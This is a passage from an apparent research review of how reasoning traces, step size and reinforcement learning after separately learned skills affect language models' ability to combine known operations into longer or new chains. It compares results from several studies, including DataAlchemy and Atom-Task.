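| Training | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
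| None | 2.5% | 64.4% |
| Random problems, answers only | 8.2% | 19.4% |
| Random problems, with reasoning | 39.1% | 79.2% |
| Different topics, with reasoning | 37.5% | 78.6% |
| Different number of steps, with reasoning | 36.6% | 79.5% |
| Different size of answer, with reasoning | 38.7% | 79.1% |

Training on the selected problems worked almost as well as training on random ones, which Liang and colleagues take as evidence that the learned patterns generalize. However, the shift was mild. They describe MetaMathQA and GSM8K as from the same family, and a filter based on keywords or step counts doesn't remove familiar kinds of solution. They also didn't measure which steps were new to the models, and Qwen could already solve most of the problems before this training.

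Training on answers alone lowered Qwen's accuracy by 45 points. Qwen learned to answer immediately and so lost the benefit of written steps, as did the models that Ariel and colleagues forced to answer without writing out their working. Qwen probably didn't forget how to do arithmetic.

### Size of the steps

In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared training data with different amounts of detail in the chain of thought. They used four generated tasks in which each step could depend on a changing set of earlier ones. Models trained only on answers averaged about 80% accuracy in-distribution and 10% out-of-distribution. Training on more detailed chains raised out-of-distribution accuracy, and models trained this way matched the answer-only models with as little as a fifth of the data.

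In their explanation, a model trained on problems of only two lengths can take a shortcut by recognizing the length and applying a separate memorized pattern to each, which fails on any third length. A detailed chain makes a model less likely to learn this shortcut, because the solution to a short problem is also the beginning of the solution to a longer one. A model that has learned to solve a 20-item problem one item at a time has passed through the states of a 15-item problem along the way.

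Wang and colleagues always chose test lengths between the two training lengths, partly to keep unfamiliar tokens out of the test. The result therefore shows only that small steps helped models fill a gap in the training lengths, which is easier than going beyond the longest one.

They also recommend repeating earlier information close to where the model needs it, in the order the steps depend on it. They argue on theoretical grounds that attention has limited precision and can miss a fact that lies too far back. Writing out the current state in Atom-Task similarly keeps earlier information close to where the model needs it.

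### Reinforcement learning after single skills

Fine-tuning on solutions trains a model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for correct answers. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning helps a model combine skills it learned separately.

In one study, researchers generated biographies of invented people and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on two skills, recalling facts stored in its weights and finding facts in the prompt. The combined task required both. For example, to name the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor, the model might read in the prompt who the editor is and then recall the partner from training. Each question involved two to five such links.

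| Fine-tuning data | Chains of relations seen in training | New combinations of known relations | At least one relation absent from the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each skill separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined task | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on the combined task leads to memorization. The last column supports this, but the middle column doesn't fit it well, because a model that had only memorized complete chains of relations could not have answered 76% of the questions with new combinations. Here too, varied training made recombination possible. The first row also shows that knowing two skills isn't enough to combine them reliably.

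Cheng and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning on the combined task. Models that had first learned the separate skills improved greatly, while those fine-tuned directly on the combined task gained almost nothing. On questions with unseen relations, starting from separate skills gave better final results at every split they tried of the combined data between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On familiar chains, direct fine-tuning did slightly better when it received more than 70% of that data.

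Models that lacked one of the two skills did not generalize well after the same reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that a reward can only strengthen solutions the model sometimes produces. The models still trained on combined questions during reinforcement learning, so it did not create the combined ability from separate skills alone. The models that began with separate skills had also trained on additional data about half the size of the full combined set.

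### Which training data supports longer and newer chains

DataAlchemy and Atom-Task pose similar problems, so their differences suggest which conditions matter.

| | DataAlchemy | Atom-Task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Untrained, or LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B | Pretrained Qwen3-4B |
| Operations | Two, with a third in some tests | Five |
| Practice with an operation outside the tested combination | Always in pairs, often with the same partner | As single steps |
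| Chain lengths in the training data | Usually one | One, or a mixture of up to three |
| Fine-tuning of pretrained models | About 3 million examples | 15,000 examples or fewer |
| Demonstration in the prompt | None | One in the main tests |
| New combination of known operations | 0.01%, or 8.5% for LLaMA3-8B | 67% to 87% at nine steps |

Pretraining can't fully explain the difference between the DataAlchemy and Atom-Task results, because a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed on DataAlchemy and a 4-billion-parameter one succeeded on Atom-Task. The demonstration can't fully explain it either, since Atom-Task accuracy stayed high without one. Both formats also include the remaining operations, but only Atom-Task repeats the current input and the full list at every step.

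The range of combinations in training is a more likely cause. With two operations, the first can be enough to predict the second, so the model can predict it without reading the list. A model trained on four operations in varied chains makes many mistakes if it ignores the list, so it has to learn to follow it. It can then follow a list with a familiar operation in an unfamiliar place. In the regression experiments, models similarly needed many widely spread tasks before they generalized to the rest.

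Chains longer than those in training pose a further difficulty, because they lead to states that short problems don't contain. Atom-Task's model learned the operations from single steps, but adding even short chains to its training raised nine-step accuracy from 22% to 79%. Including some five-step chains raised it to 90%. The total number of training steps was the same, so the gain came from practice in the states that occur partway through a solution, not from more repetitions of each operation.

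The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each condition contributes. Training DataAlchemy's models from scratch on five or more operations, with the same number of examples, would test the effect of variety without pretraining. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on three of the four pairs, with 15,000 examples instead of 3 million, would show whether the length of the fine-tuning caused the pretrained models to ignore their instructions.
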